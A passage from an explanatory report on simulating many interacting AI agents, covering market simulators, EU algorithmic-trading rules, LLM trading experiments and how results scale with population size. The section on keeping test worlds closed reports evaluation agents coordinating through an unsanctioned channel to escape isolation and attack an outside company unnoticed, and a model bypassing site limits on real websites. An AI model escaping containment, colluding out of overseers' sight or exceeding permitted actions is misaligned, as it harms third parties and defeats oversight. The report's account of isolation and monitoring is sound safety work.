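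As in BazaarBench, the test starts with accounts that already have a history, but testing changes that history and makes the accounts less useful. For example, once Sapienz has opened every new message in an account, there are no notifications left to test. Meta therefore retires each account after a set number of uses.

The bots in these populations are fairly simple. Each has a persona that sets how often it uses features such as posting or replying. A platform could give the same kind of account to language-model agents, and Microsoft's test of agents on a live internal platform was a step toward this. But WW's bots can only take the actions the mechanism offers them. An agent with a browser or a command line can attempt actions the testers didn't anticipate, which makes the agent much harder to isolate.

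### Keeping the test world closed

Ahlgren and colleagues want isolation in WW to protect users, keep the bots' activity out of the company's statistics, and prevent the bots from crashing the live platform or using up its computing capacity. Engineers can run the bots on a separate copy of the platform, or on the shared platform with strict limits on what they can reach. WW takes the second approach, using the platform's privacy rules and the mechanism to keep bots and people apart.

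Two cases in 2026 showed that isolation can fail with language-model agents even at leading AI companies. The more serious one began in July, during an OpenAI evaluation of cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

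METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research over six days at OpenAI's offices. The roughly 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning contained so much text that the reviewers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The review covered mainly 7 to 13 July and left out OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The exact counts may therefore be somewhat off, but the agents' collaboration is not in doubt.

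The agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. A containment test with one agent would have missed this, so testers should also check whether a group can escape. This is especially important in an ecosystem simulation, where the agents have to communicate and the barrier can only go around the whole group.

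The breach also makes the evaluation's measurements less reliable. If 1,200 agents work separately, a tester can treat their results as 1,200 separate attempts. Once the agents share information, their results are no longer independent, and a high success rate may reflect one discovery that spread through the group.

The second case had milder consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes unintended actions by its model Claude on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one type of incident, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the incidents it had found had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company still cut off live web access for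 its internal evaluations.

Keeping agents off the real websites they will use in deployment makes the tests safer but less realistic. Testers can recover some of the realism with copies of the sites, test accounts and simulated money. But they have to build and maintain those copies, and an agent may behave differently if it notices that a site is fake.

Isolation also needs monitoring during the run, because a barrier can be set up wrongly or fail partway through. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In a simulation with many agents, stopping the whole run would be safer than ending one agent's task, because that agent may already have passed what it found to the others.

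## Market simulators for trading algorithms

Trading firms had to test programs that affect one another long before language-model agents existed. A trading algorithm is a program that decides when to buy or sell a security, how much, and at what price. The usual first test is a replay, or backtest, in which the firm feeds the algorithm a recording of past orders and prices and calculates how it would have performed. The firm doesn't have to simulate other traders, because the recording contains the orders of thousands of real ones, but those orders don't change in response to the algorithm's trades.

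### A sale that looks harmless in replay

Most stock exchanges keep a limit order book for each stock, a list of standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks), each with a price and a quantity. An order for immediate sale goes to the highest bid first, and any quantity left over goes to the next highest.

Suppose an algorithm has to sell 5,000 shares and sends five orders of 1,000, one per minute. In the recording, the best bid at the start of every minute is for 1,000 shares at 10.00 euros, so each order sells at that price and the firm raises 50,000 euros. The bid reappears every minute because nobody sold into it on the day of the recording.

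A simulator could replace the recording with traders who follow two rules. Buyers lower their best bid by 2 cents after every 1,000 shares sold, because they suspect more sales are coming. A trend-following program sells 1,000 shares right after the algorithm sells, whenever the bid is at least 4 cents below its starting price.

| Minute | Algorithm's price in replay | Algorithm's price when traders react | Best bid at end of minute when traders react |
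|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.98 |
| 2 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 9.94 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 9.94 | 9.90 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 9.90 | 9.86 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 9.86 | 9.82 |

The firm now raises 49,680 euros, only 0.64 per cent less than in the replay, and might well accept that cost. The market price, however, has fallen by 18 cents, or 1.8 per cent, and the trend follower caused 8 cents of that fall. If another fund had an automatic order to sell once the bid reached 9.85, it would start selling in the fifth minute. The outcome depends on which other traders are in the market and what triggers them to trade, as it does with Granovetter's rioters.

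A more careful replay can fill a large sell order partly at the lower bids in the recording, or subtract an estimated cost for moving the price. These corrections may be good enough for a firm that wants to know its own average cost, and very small orders hardly need them. However, they can't show which other programs would start selling in response.

### An exchange full of programs

Nasdaq used an agent-based market model in the late 1990s to study smaller price increments. But researchers outside trading firms had no detailed simulator they could all use, so Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) built ABIDES, an open-source simulator that can run tens of thousands of traders against a simulated exchange.

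The exchange is one of the agents. It keeps the order book, matches buyers with sellers, and sends out confirmations and prices. Byrd and colleagues modelled its messages on Nasdaq's published formats for orders and market data. Traders cannot read each other's memory, so they learn about the market only through messages.

A central program, the kernel, holds all messages in a queue sorted by delivery time. It delivers the earliest one, lets the recipient react, adds any replies to the queue, and moves the clock straight to the next delivery. The clock counts in nanoseconds, but the simulator does no computation for the time between deliveries.

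The tester can set how long messages take between any two agents and how long each agent takes to process them. Suppose the exchange announces a fall in price. A market maker, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell, receives the news after 0.2 milliseconds, processes it for 0.1, and sends a cancellation of its buy offer that takes another 0.2 to arrive. The algorithm under test receives the news after 0.1 milliseconds, processes it for 0.05, and sends a sell order that takes another 0.1. The order arrives after 0.25 milliseconds and the cancellation after 0.5, so the algorithm can sell at the market maker's outdated price.

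These delays matter even more for language models. A model that takes two seconds to answer would act on prices that faster programs had already changed. If the tester pauses the market while the model generates its answer, the model gets an advantage that it won't have in deployment.

The other agents are background traders. Some trade on a noisy estimate of what the share is worth, some are market makers, and others buy after rises and sell after falls. The tester adds the algorithm as one more agent and runs the same simulated day with and without it. ABIDES gives each agent its own stream of random numbers, so adding the algorithm doesn't change the random numbers the others receive. Any difference in price between the two runs is therefore due to the algorithm and the other agents' reactions to it. Byrd and colleagues used such experiments to measure how far large orders move the price.

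The background traders still follow rules that somebody wrote. In the order-book example, the 1.8 per cent fall came from the assumptions about the buyers and the trend follower. An interactive simulator lets the tester vary these assumptions, but it does not supply the right values.

### When a simulated market looks real

Modellers often judge a simulated market by whether its prices behave statistically like real ones. Cont (2001) collected the main regularities, which economists call stylised facts, in *Empirical Properties of Asset Returns*. They mostly concern returns, the relative changes in price from one period to the next:

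r(t) = ln p(t) − ln p(t−1)

Here p(t) is the price at time t. Except over very short intervals, one return barely helps predict the next, so the correlation between r(t) and r(t+k) is close to zero. The correlation between their sizes, |r(t)| and |r(t+k)|, is positive and falls slowly as k grows, because turbulent days tend to cluster. Trading volume also tends to be high when prices move a lot.

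Extreme returns are far more common than they would be if daily returns followed a bell curve, in which case a fall of five standard deviations would occur about once in 14,000 years of trading. Stock markets have had several such falls in a single century, including one of about a fifth in the United States on 19 October 1987.

A simulator that fails these checks is flawed, but passing them is only weak evidence that its traders react realistically to the algorithm. A replayed recording of a real market matches every regularity, yet none of its traders react to the algorithm.

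Interactive simulators can have the same problem. Two simulators might differ only in whether their market makers keep buying or withdraw when someone sells 5,000 shares within five minutes. If no background trader ever sells that much so quickly, both simulators produce the same prices until the new algorithm arrives, and no statistic from before then will differ between them.

A more relevant check is whether large orders move the simulated price as they move real ones. In real markets, an order four times as large typically moves the price only about twice as far, which is known as the square-root law. A simulator with the buyers from the order-book example, who always lower their bids by 2 cents per 1,000 shares, would fail this check because its price moves in proportion to order size. Even a simulator that passes has only reproduced reactions to the kinds of orders traders already send.

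### What EU law requires

The European Union's 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments, known as MiFID II, requires firms to ensure that their algorithmic trading systems are fully tested. Trading venues, such as stock exchanges, must make their members test algorithms and must provide environments for the tests. The European Commission published the detailed rules in 2017, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589 for firms and Delegated Regulation 2017/584 for venues.

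Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, it must test the algorithm to ensure that it does not behave in an unintended way or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working effectively in stressed markets. The firm must run these tests separately from its live systems. It must also run a conformance test to check that the algorithm works properly with the venue's order matching and data feeds.

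The firm then limits the number of securities the algorithm may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may hold, and the number of venues it may use. Such limits can contain an accident like Knight Capital's in 2012, when faulty software cost the company over 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes. Once a year, the firm must also test its systems with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

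Venues must require members to certify that they have tested each algorithm to avoid disorderly trading, and to explain how they tested it. The test environment can be a simulation that reproduces the live market as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions. The venue may instead offer test symbols, which are fictitious securities that members can trade without affecting real ones.

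Neither regulation expressly requires a firm to test its algorithm against other firms' algorithms. The conformance test covers the connection to the exchange, and the annual test covers capacity. The duty to avoid disorderly trading comes closest, since a firm probably couldn't meet it without considering how others react. But the firm chooses the method, and the rules seem to allow replaying data from a few bad trading days. Testing against rivals' algorithms is also difficult in practice, because firms keep their algorithms secret and have little reason to run their real strategies in a shared test environment.

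### Language models as traders

In the trading experiment from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a shared source of information turned helpful agents into harmful ones. Testing each firm's algorithm separately would miss this danger. The experiment simulated a market in a single share over 100 rounds. The share's true value started at 100, rose to 120 in round 33, and fell to 90 in round 66. Language-model traders saw a noisy signal of this value, while noise traders bought and sold at random.

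The simulator has no order book. After each round, the price changes by δ × (purchases − sales) / N, where N is the number of traders and δ sets how easily orders move the price. For example, with 100 traders and a δ of 0.5, net sales of 200 shares would lower the price by 1.

The researchers ran each condition five times, each time with copies of a single language model alongside the noise traders. Prices tracked the true value better as language models replaced noise traders, but more capable models did not do better than weaker ones. When language models made up the whole trading population, the average gap between price and value was largest with the most capable of the three models.

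| Model | Score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test | Shares ordered per unit of mispricing | Average gap between price and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 72.4% | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet probably did worst because it traded most cautiously, so its orders corrected the price more slowly. A human risk manager might prefer that caution.

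In the misinformation experiment, every trader received eight comments in every round, all claiming that the value signal was 25 to 30 per cent too high. A trader that believed them would value a share worth 120 at less than 100, and would sell it at 100 when it should buy. With language models as the only traders, the average gap rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only noise traders. When the comments were vague and mixed, 100 per cent of orders from all three models pushed the price the right way. With misinformation, this fell to 68 per cent for Gemini, 54 per cent for Haiku and 42 per cent for Sonnet.

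This test is harsh because the false comments were unanimous, reached everyone, and told the agents to trade on the lower value. The market also had no well-informed sceptic who could profit by buying the underpriced share. But its market maker never withdrew, whereas real ones may in a panic. The researchers ran each condition only three times, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is clear.

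The evidence that capability increases correlation comes from a separate experiment without a market. Seven models each responded to 64 trading situations. The researchers removed the part of each response that the gap between price and value could explain, then compared the remainders across all 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs had more similar remainders. Capability and a shared developer together explained 47.5 or 58.0 per cent of the variation in similarity, depending on the measure of capability, but only capability was statistically significant.

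Correlation matters because it stops errors from cancelling out. If the leftovers have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average over N traders is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. The researchers estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. The variance is therefore about 0.011 with ten traders and still 0.010 with a thousand. If the traders' errors were independent, the variance with a thousand would be only 0.00002.

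Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, reach a similar floor in theory, with illustrative numbers, in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They recommend limiting the financial system's dependence on any single model. The trading study casts some doubt on that remedy, since pairs of models from the same developer were not significantly more alike than other pairs. However, the study lists two models from each of four developers, and its 21 pairs cover only seven models, so only three pairs share a developer, too few to rule out an effect. The pairs also overlap, with each model appearing in six of them, so the link with capability is less certain than the reported statistics suggest.

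The trading study therefore does not establish that upgrading to a better model makes a market more dangerous. To establish that, the market experiment would need many more models, preferably with several trading together.

### The Bank of England's work in 2026

The Bank of England is also concerned that AI trading agents might herd, meaning that they all buy or sell together and make a crisis worse. Early in 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee told the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to carry out stress tests specific to AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied by letter on 1 April. Her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) rejects the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened, and describes work with other countries on simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd.

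That work became Project Logos, a collaboration between the Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the partners will build an agent-based model to compare portfolio managers that follow written rules with ones that run on language models. They want to learn how the language models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The rule-based group is a useful control because conventional algorithms can herd too. The partners plan a proof-of-concept report but had published no results by the June announcement.

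In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also wants the simulations to explore remedies, including building public policy aims into the agents' objectives and a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A simulation could compare the same crisis with and without the switch, including what happens to people who urgently need to sell while trading is stopped.

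The Bank has not committed to a full stress test of this kind. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next system-wide exploratory scenario, which tests how the whole financial sector responds to a hypothetical shock. One source said the Bank had not decided anything yet. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but that is a different risk from herding by trading agents.

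Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, returned to trading agents on 11 November in his speech *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that these agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Collusion needs a different test from herding because a short simulation of a crisis could miss it. Herding agents may just react to the same news, while colluding agents can learn over many rounds to keep prices favourable to themselves.

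Later that month the committee judged that important financial functions still made only limited use of AI agents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46 per cent of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. These figures count firms of all kinds, so they don't measure AI agents' share of trading in any market. In the misinformation experiment, that share largely determined how far prices deviated from their true value.

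## How many agents a simulation needs

Testers usually simulate far fewer agents than the real system will have, because every call to a language model costs money and takes time. They therefore need to know whether their results would hold in a larger population. For example, a market of 2,000 agents may collapse with the same share of harmful agents that a market of 100 can withstand.

### Why a small population can mislead

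Chance affects small groups more than large ones. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a game played in rounds. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, and they gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. After many rounds, the whole group usually settles on one word.

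A few early choices can determine which word a small group adopts, but in a large group these chance effects average out and every run ends with the same word. In one series with GPT-4o, the smallest groups adopted the favoured word in 63 per cent of runs and the largest groups in all of them. The group size at which chance stopped mattering ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

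A failure's frequency in simulations with a few dozen agents may differ from its probability in deployment. In a larger population, a failure that occurs in 63 per cent of the small runs could become certain, and one that occurs in 37 per cent could disappear.

Some effects are too weak to see in a small group. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a social media simulator, showed agents false posts, some of which started with one dislike. The dislike made no visible difference with 100 agents, but with 10,000, the disliked posts drew clearly more disagreement in the comments.

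Other effects fade as the population grows. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) simulated agents that punish cheats they have heard about. Each victim told four randomly chosen agents about the cheat. When the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75 to 1.3 per cent, and punishment almost stopped. A public record of cheating kept that share at about 93 per cent.

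That experiment used rule-based agents, but the same thing happened with language models. Gossip led to ten punishments in a group of 8 agents but none in a group of 64, where it reached none of the 945 decisions. A marketplace that relies on agents warning each other about dishonest sellers could pass a small test and fail after launch.

Wu and Xiao found that the population size at which gossip fails is proportional to the number of agents each report reaches times how long the report lasts. An earlier version of the experiment, with limited memory and a different cutoff, did not follow this rule. Some mechanisms hardly depend on size. When agents dealt only with a fixed set of neighbours, they cooperated as much with 10 agents as with 100,000.

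### WolfSociety

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how population size changes the danger from harmful agents. Its agents trade in a shared market and exchange messages over a social network for 30 simulated days. In the main scenario, the harmful agents run a pump-and-dump scheme. They buy a thinly traded asset for five days, promote it for ten, and sell it to the agents that believed them.

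A run counts as a collapse if, on any day, the harmful message has spread widely and the market is also badly disrupted. The program calculates a severity score for each day:

S = min( q / 0.55, max( d / 0.21, L / 0.85 ) )

Here q measures how far the message has spread, d how distorted the price is, and L how hard it has become to trade. The run counts as a collapse if S reaches 1. Suppose q is 0.66, d is 0.189 and L is 0.34. Dividing each by its cutoff gives ratios of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The larger of the two market ratios is 0.9, which is below 1.2, so S is 0.9 and the market has narrowly avoided collapse. Zhang and colleagues chose the three cutoffs in advance, but they do not correspond to any real regulatory limits.

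For each population size, the researchers tried several proportions of harmful agents, with twelve runs for each, and estimated the proportion at which half the runs would collapse.

| Agents | Harmful share at which half the runs collapse | Number of harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7.2 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11.0 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30.0 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44.0 |

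The share of harmful agents that a market could withstand fell by more than half as the market grew, while the number rose from about 5 to 44. A tester who applied the smallest market's 4.7 per cent to a market of 2,000 agents would expect it to withstand about 90 harmful agents, twice as many as it could. A tester who assumed that five harmful agents are always enough to disrupt a market would underestimate how many the larger one could withstand.

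The last two rows are the least certain. In both, the halfway point is the highest share the researchers tested, and one fewer collapse among the twelve runs would have put it outside the tested range.

In separate experiments, the number of harmful agents stayed fixed, at between 1 and 12, while the population around them grew. Where fewer than half the runs collapsed, a tenfold increase in population cut the severity to about an eighth. Severity also fell under a different rule for how the market's capacity to absorb trades grew with the population.

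Further tests varied how the agents interacted, in populations of 300 and 1,000. Doubling the average number of connections lowered the halfway share by 1.7 percentage points. Making the agents follow received messages more closely changed the share by only 0.3 points, which could be chance. When agents could not pass the harmful message on, the chance of collapse stayed below 50% at every share tested.

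The spread of the message largely determined the result. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the two market cutoffs and kept only the one for spread, the result did not change at any of the six sizes. WolfSociety is therefore better evidence about how a rumour travels than about how a market breaks down.

A network of agents is hard to shrink without changing its structure. Suppose each agent on a platform of a million has 1,000 contacts, or 0.1 per cent of the population. In a simulation of 1,000 agents, keeping the same number of contacts would connect practically every agent to every other, while keeping the same percentage would leave each agent with only one contact.

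The researchers also replaced their language model, DeepSeek V3.2, with five others. With each, the halfway share fell from 5.25–5.5 per cent at 100 agents to 2.6–2.8 per cent at 1,000. This is weaker support than it seems, because language models controlled at most 5 of the 100 agents and 9 of the 1,000. The other agents followed written rules, and a version with no language models showed a similar decline, from 4.75 to 3.0 per cent.

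Some evidence comes from groups of language-model agents, although it concerns opinions, not markets. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents using three models. As groups grew, the majority's pull stayed the same or increased slightly, while the model's own bias had less effect. A majority could therefore probably mislead a larger group at least as easily as a smaller one.

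### From 2,000 agents to a million

Zhang and colleagues fitted a power law to their six results. If α(N) is the halfway share in a population of N, and we start from the measured value at 100 agents, the law is:

α(N) = 4.7% × (N / 100)^(−0.222)

For 2,000 agents, 20^(−0.222) is about 0.51, so the predicted share of harmful agents is 2.4 per cent, close to the measured 2.2 per cent. For a million agents, 10,000^(−0.222) is about 0.13, so the predicted share is 0.6 per cent, or about 6,000 agents.

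The figure of 6,000 is an extrapolation to a population of a million, 500 times the largest in the experiment, so a small change in the exponent changes the estimate a lot. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.152 to 0.283, which corresponds to estimates from 11,600 harmful agents down to 3,500. Leaving out the uncertain result for 2,000 agents lowers the exponent to 0.176 and raises the estimate to about 9,300.

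Even this range depends on the same law holding up to a million agents. *Indirect tipping* (2026) examined how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention among language-model agents. The required share varied with population size at first but levelled off beyond a certain size. If the share in WolfSociety levelled off at 2.2 per cent, it would take 22,000 harmful agents to threaten a market of a million.

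The exponent also depends on how the agents interact. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran a simple threshold model, similar to Granovetter's crowd, in which four agents were enough to tip a population of 2,000. The exponent in that model was 0.692, about three times as large.

A fitted law is more useful for predicting the next, somewhat larger run, because the tester can then do that run and check the prediction. Zhang and colleagues did something similar by leaving out one population size at a time and predicting its result from the other five. The power law's predictions were typically off by about 10 per cent. A different method, based on how severe the milder runs were, predicted 1.1 per cent for 2,000 agents, half the measured share.

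If the result stops changing over several doublings of the population, there is less reason to add more agents. A result that is still changing at the largest size the tester can run does not show what will happen at full scale. A release to a small share of users can have the same problem.

### What the model calls cost

The number of model calls in a run is easy to estimate:

calls = agents × steps × calls per agent per step

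A market with 1,000 agents that each make one call per simulated hour needs 720,000 calls to simulate 30 days. A market with a million agents needs 720 million, and each repeat run needs the same number again. WolfSociety's short calls cost one or two hundredths of a cent each, depending on whether the reported number of calls includes answers reused from storage. At that price, one run with a million agents would cost roughly 70,000 to 150,000 dollars. Agents that use tools and read long documents would cost far more.

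Most simulations reduce computation by leaving many agents idle. In the largest OASIS run, a million ordinary agents each had a 1 per cent chance of acting in each of 60 steps. Agents acted 0.6 times on average, and about 55 per cent never acted at all. The run covered only three simulated hours but took up to a week on 24 A100 AI processors.

A smaller population can give each agent many more turns. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) describes a social network of 1,024 agents in which ten agents take a turn in each of 2,500 steps, or about 24 turns per agent. A run took between 2 and 11 hours on a single A100.

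### Ways to save, and what they remove

One language model call can serve many similar agents. In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used the open-source framework AgentTorch to simulate 8.4 million New York residents during the COVID-19 pandemic. They grouped the residents into archetypes by characteristics such as age and income. For each archetype, they asked a language model several times whether such a person would go to work that week. If two thirds of the answers were yes, each resident in the group had a two-thirds chance of going to work. This took about 400 queries for each weekly decision, instead of millions.

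Archetypes were compared with two alternatives, with a limit of 300 queries per step. One alternative used written rules for all 8.4 million residents, and the other gave each of 300 residents a language model and scaled up the results.

| Method | Residents simulated | Error in forecasting unemployment | Error in forecasting infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
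| Written rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| One language model per resident | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

In this case, simple agents at full scale had lower mean squared errors than sophisticated ones in a tiny sample. The comparison doesn't show that archetypes behave more realistically than individual agents would in a population of the same size.

Archetypes remove the differences within a group, so two residents of the same type have the same odds of taking an action, whatever has happened to them personally. Rare behaviour can also vanish. If a model would choose some action 10 per cent of the time, there is a 73 per cent chance that three queries will not produce it, and then no one in the simulated group will ever take it. That may be acceptable for forecasting unemployment, but it is a serious flaw in a search for unusual failures.

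Flint and colleagues used a more faithful shortcut for their word game. They calculated in advance how likely the model was to choose each word for every possible state of an agent's memory, and stored the probabilities in a table. This was possible because the agents had a short memory and only two words to choose from. A purchasing agent that reads messages has far too many possible states for such a table.

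Testers can also mix language-model agents with rule-based ones, as WolfSociety does. Rule-based agents cost almost nothing to run, but they only follow the rules they are given, so they cannot invent a new fraud or misread a message in an unexpected way. It makes sense to run the agent under test on its real model and use cheaper agents for the background population. Varying the mix in a smaller simulation can then show whether the results depend on it.

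In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) used surrogates, small neural networks trained to imitate a language model's decisions. They simulated a population of 10,000 with surrogates making 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the decisions, and opinions followed broadly the same course each time.

Better software can make the same simulation run faster. Each agent may have its own stored context and its own adapter, a small add-on that customises the model, and a processor has room for only some of these at once. Ordinary software loads an agent's data only when the agent needs the model, so the agent has to wait. *ScaleSim* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates which agents will need the model next and loads their data in advance. For example, if two agents are walking towards each other, they will probably soon need the model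 for a conversation.

ScaleSim ran up to 1.74 times as fast as the standard software in tests with 25 to 1,000 agents, about 20 per cent of them active at once. It does not simplify the agents, so it need not make them less diverse. However, the tests used copies of one adapter under different names, so they did not test how a varied population would behave. Running time still grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, and a 1.74-fold speed-up is small compared with the thousandfold increase from a thousand agents to a million.

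### The largest simulations so far

The largest simulations use very little language-model reasoning per agent. Guan and colleagues simulated how opinions spread among a billion agents, but a surrogate made most of the decisions. The agents came from only 10,000 personal profiles, so about 100,000 agents shared each profile. *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 25 million agents across 13 separate runs, the largest of which had 5 million. Its simulations used prototype agents to reduce the number of model calls.

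*YuLan-OneSim* (2025) lists GenSim as supporting 100,000 agents and AgentScope as supporting a million. AgentSociety simulates a city in which over 10,000 language-model agents work, travel and shop, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

| Simulation | Agents in one run | Language-model reasoning per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, surrogate | 1 billion | Little or none during the run |
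| Chopra and colleagues | 8.4 million | One query per 21,000 agents for each weekly decision |
| He and colleagues | Up to 5 million | Reduced by using prototype agents |
| Guan and colleagues, mixed | 1 million | A language model handled half of the interactions |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 million | About 0.6 turns in the whole run |

A very large population makes results more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. When Guan and colleagues ran the billion-agent simulation five times, the share of agents holding each opinion varied by less than 0.01 per cent. But in a separate check on one topic, the surrogate and the language model it imitated differed by 8.6 percentage points in the share of conversations that changed an agent's mind, an error that adding more agents would not correct.

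## Representing agents from many vendors

A tester can choose how many agents to simulate, but other companies decide how most agents in an open market work. Suppose the fifty kettle sellers buy their pricing agents from four vendors, and one shop wants to know whether adding its own agent could start a price war. The shop cannot see the prompts its rivals' agents follow or the tools they use. An agent told to undercut the cheapest rival every hour will behave very differently from one told to protect a profit margin, even if both run on the same model. Vendors can also update their agents at any time, and the shop can only guess how many sellers use each vendor's agent.

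Incentives are just as hard to observe. If shops choose an agent by the profit it earns them, a vendor can win customers by making its agent more aggressive, even when this harms the market as a whole. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They also point out that when agents belong to many people and organisations, nobody may be able to observe the state of the whole system. Reid and colleagues leave agents under separate control to future work.

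### Getting other companies' agents into the test

The cheapest method is to build stand-ins for vendors' agents from public models. The tester picks a model for each vendor and writes plausible instructions, without anyone's cooperation. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026), for example, compares 13 models from six vendors using data from 80,100 simulated games. BIS and its partners appear to be using a similar method in Project Logos.

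Stand-ins can show that a failure is possible with plausible rivals, but they leave out the vendors' private prompts, tools and extra training. Using one model to play every vendor would make the simulation even less realistic, because models from different providers cooperate differently, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

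Vendors could instead connect their real agents to the simulated market through a common interface, as agents do in Magentic Marketplace. Shared standards make this easier. Agent2Agent covers messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data. The tester can observe how the real agents behave, and the vendors don't have to reveal their prompts. But each agent runs on its vendor's servers, so the vendor could recognise the test and substitute a better-behaved version. The tester also can't speed the agents up, and needs each vendor's help to clear their memories before each run.

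A tournament gives vendors a reason to contribute agents to a simulation. The organiser publishes the rules of a simulated market, and competitors submit agents to trade in it. AI researchers did this for years in the Trading Agent Competition. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, report that its 2003 supply-chain contest had bouts of ruinous price cutting, which researchers could explain only by analysing the strategies afterwards. Different groups had built those strategies independently, and a single team would probably have produced less variety. But competitors build agents to win the tournament, and these may differ from the ones they sell.

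A neutral host can run the agents itself and keep each vendor's submission secret from the others. If vendors hand over their agents as sealed software, the host can fix the versions, reset the memories and repeat each run. This should produce the best evidence, but it is the most expensive approach because the host needs strong security, a lot of computing power and a contract with every vendor. Some vendors will also refuse to let a valuable model leave their servers.

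The host should also keep its scenarios secret so that vendors can't train for them, though secrecy may not be enough. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated an industry with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator and 51 groups of consumers. The developers never saw exactly how each benchmark weighted different skills, but they improved their estimates whenever a score differed from what they expected. Switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues treat these results as hypotheses, but the learning process is plausible, and a host that reuses the same scenarios will gradually reveal them.

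### Testing mixtures when nobody knows the shares

Even with all four vendors' agents, the tester still doesn't know how much of the market each vendor has. One solution is to test many possible mixtures. If the tester divides the market into n equal blocks and assigns each block to one of m vendors, the number of different mixtures is:

(n + m − 1)! / (n! × (m − 1)!)

With four vendors and shares in steps of 25 per cent, n and m are both 4, so there are 7! / (4! × 3!) = 35 mixtures. Four of them have a single vendor, 18 have two, 12 have three, and one has all four in equal shares. At 20 runs per mixture, the tester needs 700 runs. Steps of 10 per cent would give 286 mixtures, and steps of 5 per cent would give 1,771.

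The results may make the true shares less important. If the market fails only when vendor A has at least half of it, the tester just needs to know whether A could plausibly get that large. If the market fails in most mixtures, the exact shares hardly matter. The tester can also try smaller changes in share around the point where failures begin.

A coarse grid contains no small vendors, which is a serious gap. In WolfSociety, harmful agents made up less than 5 per cent of the market when half the runs collapsed. The tester should therefore add some mixtures in which one vendor has only a few per cent of the market.

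### Which mixtures would last

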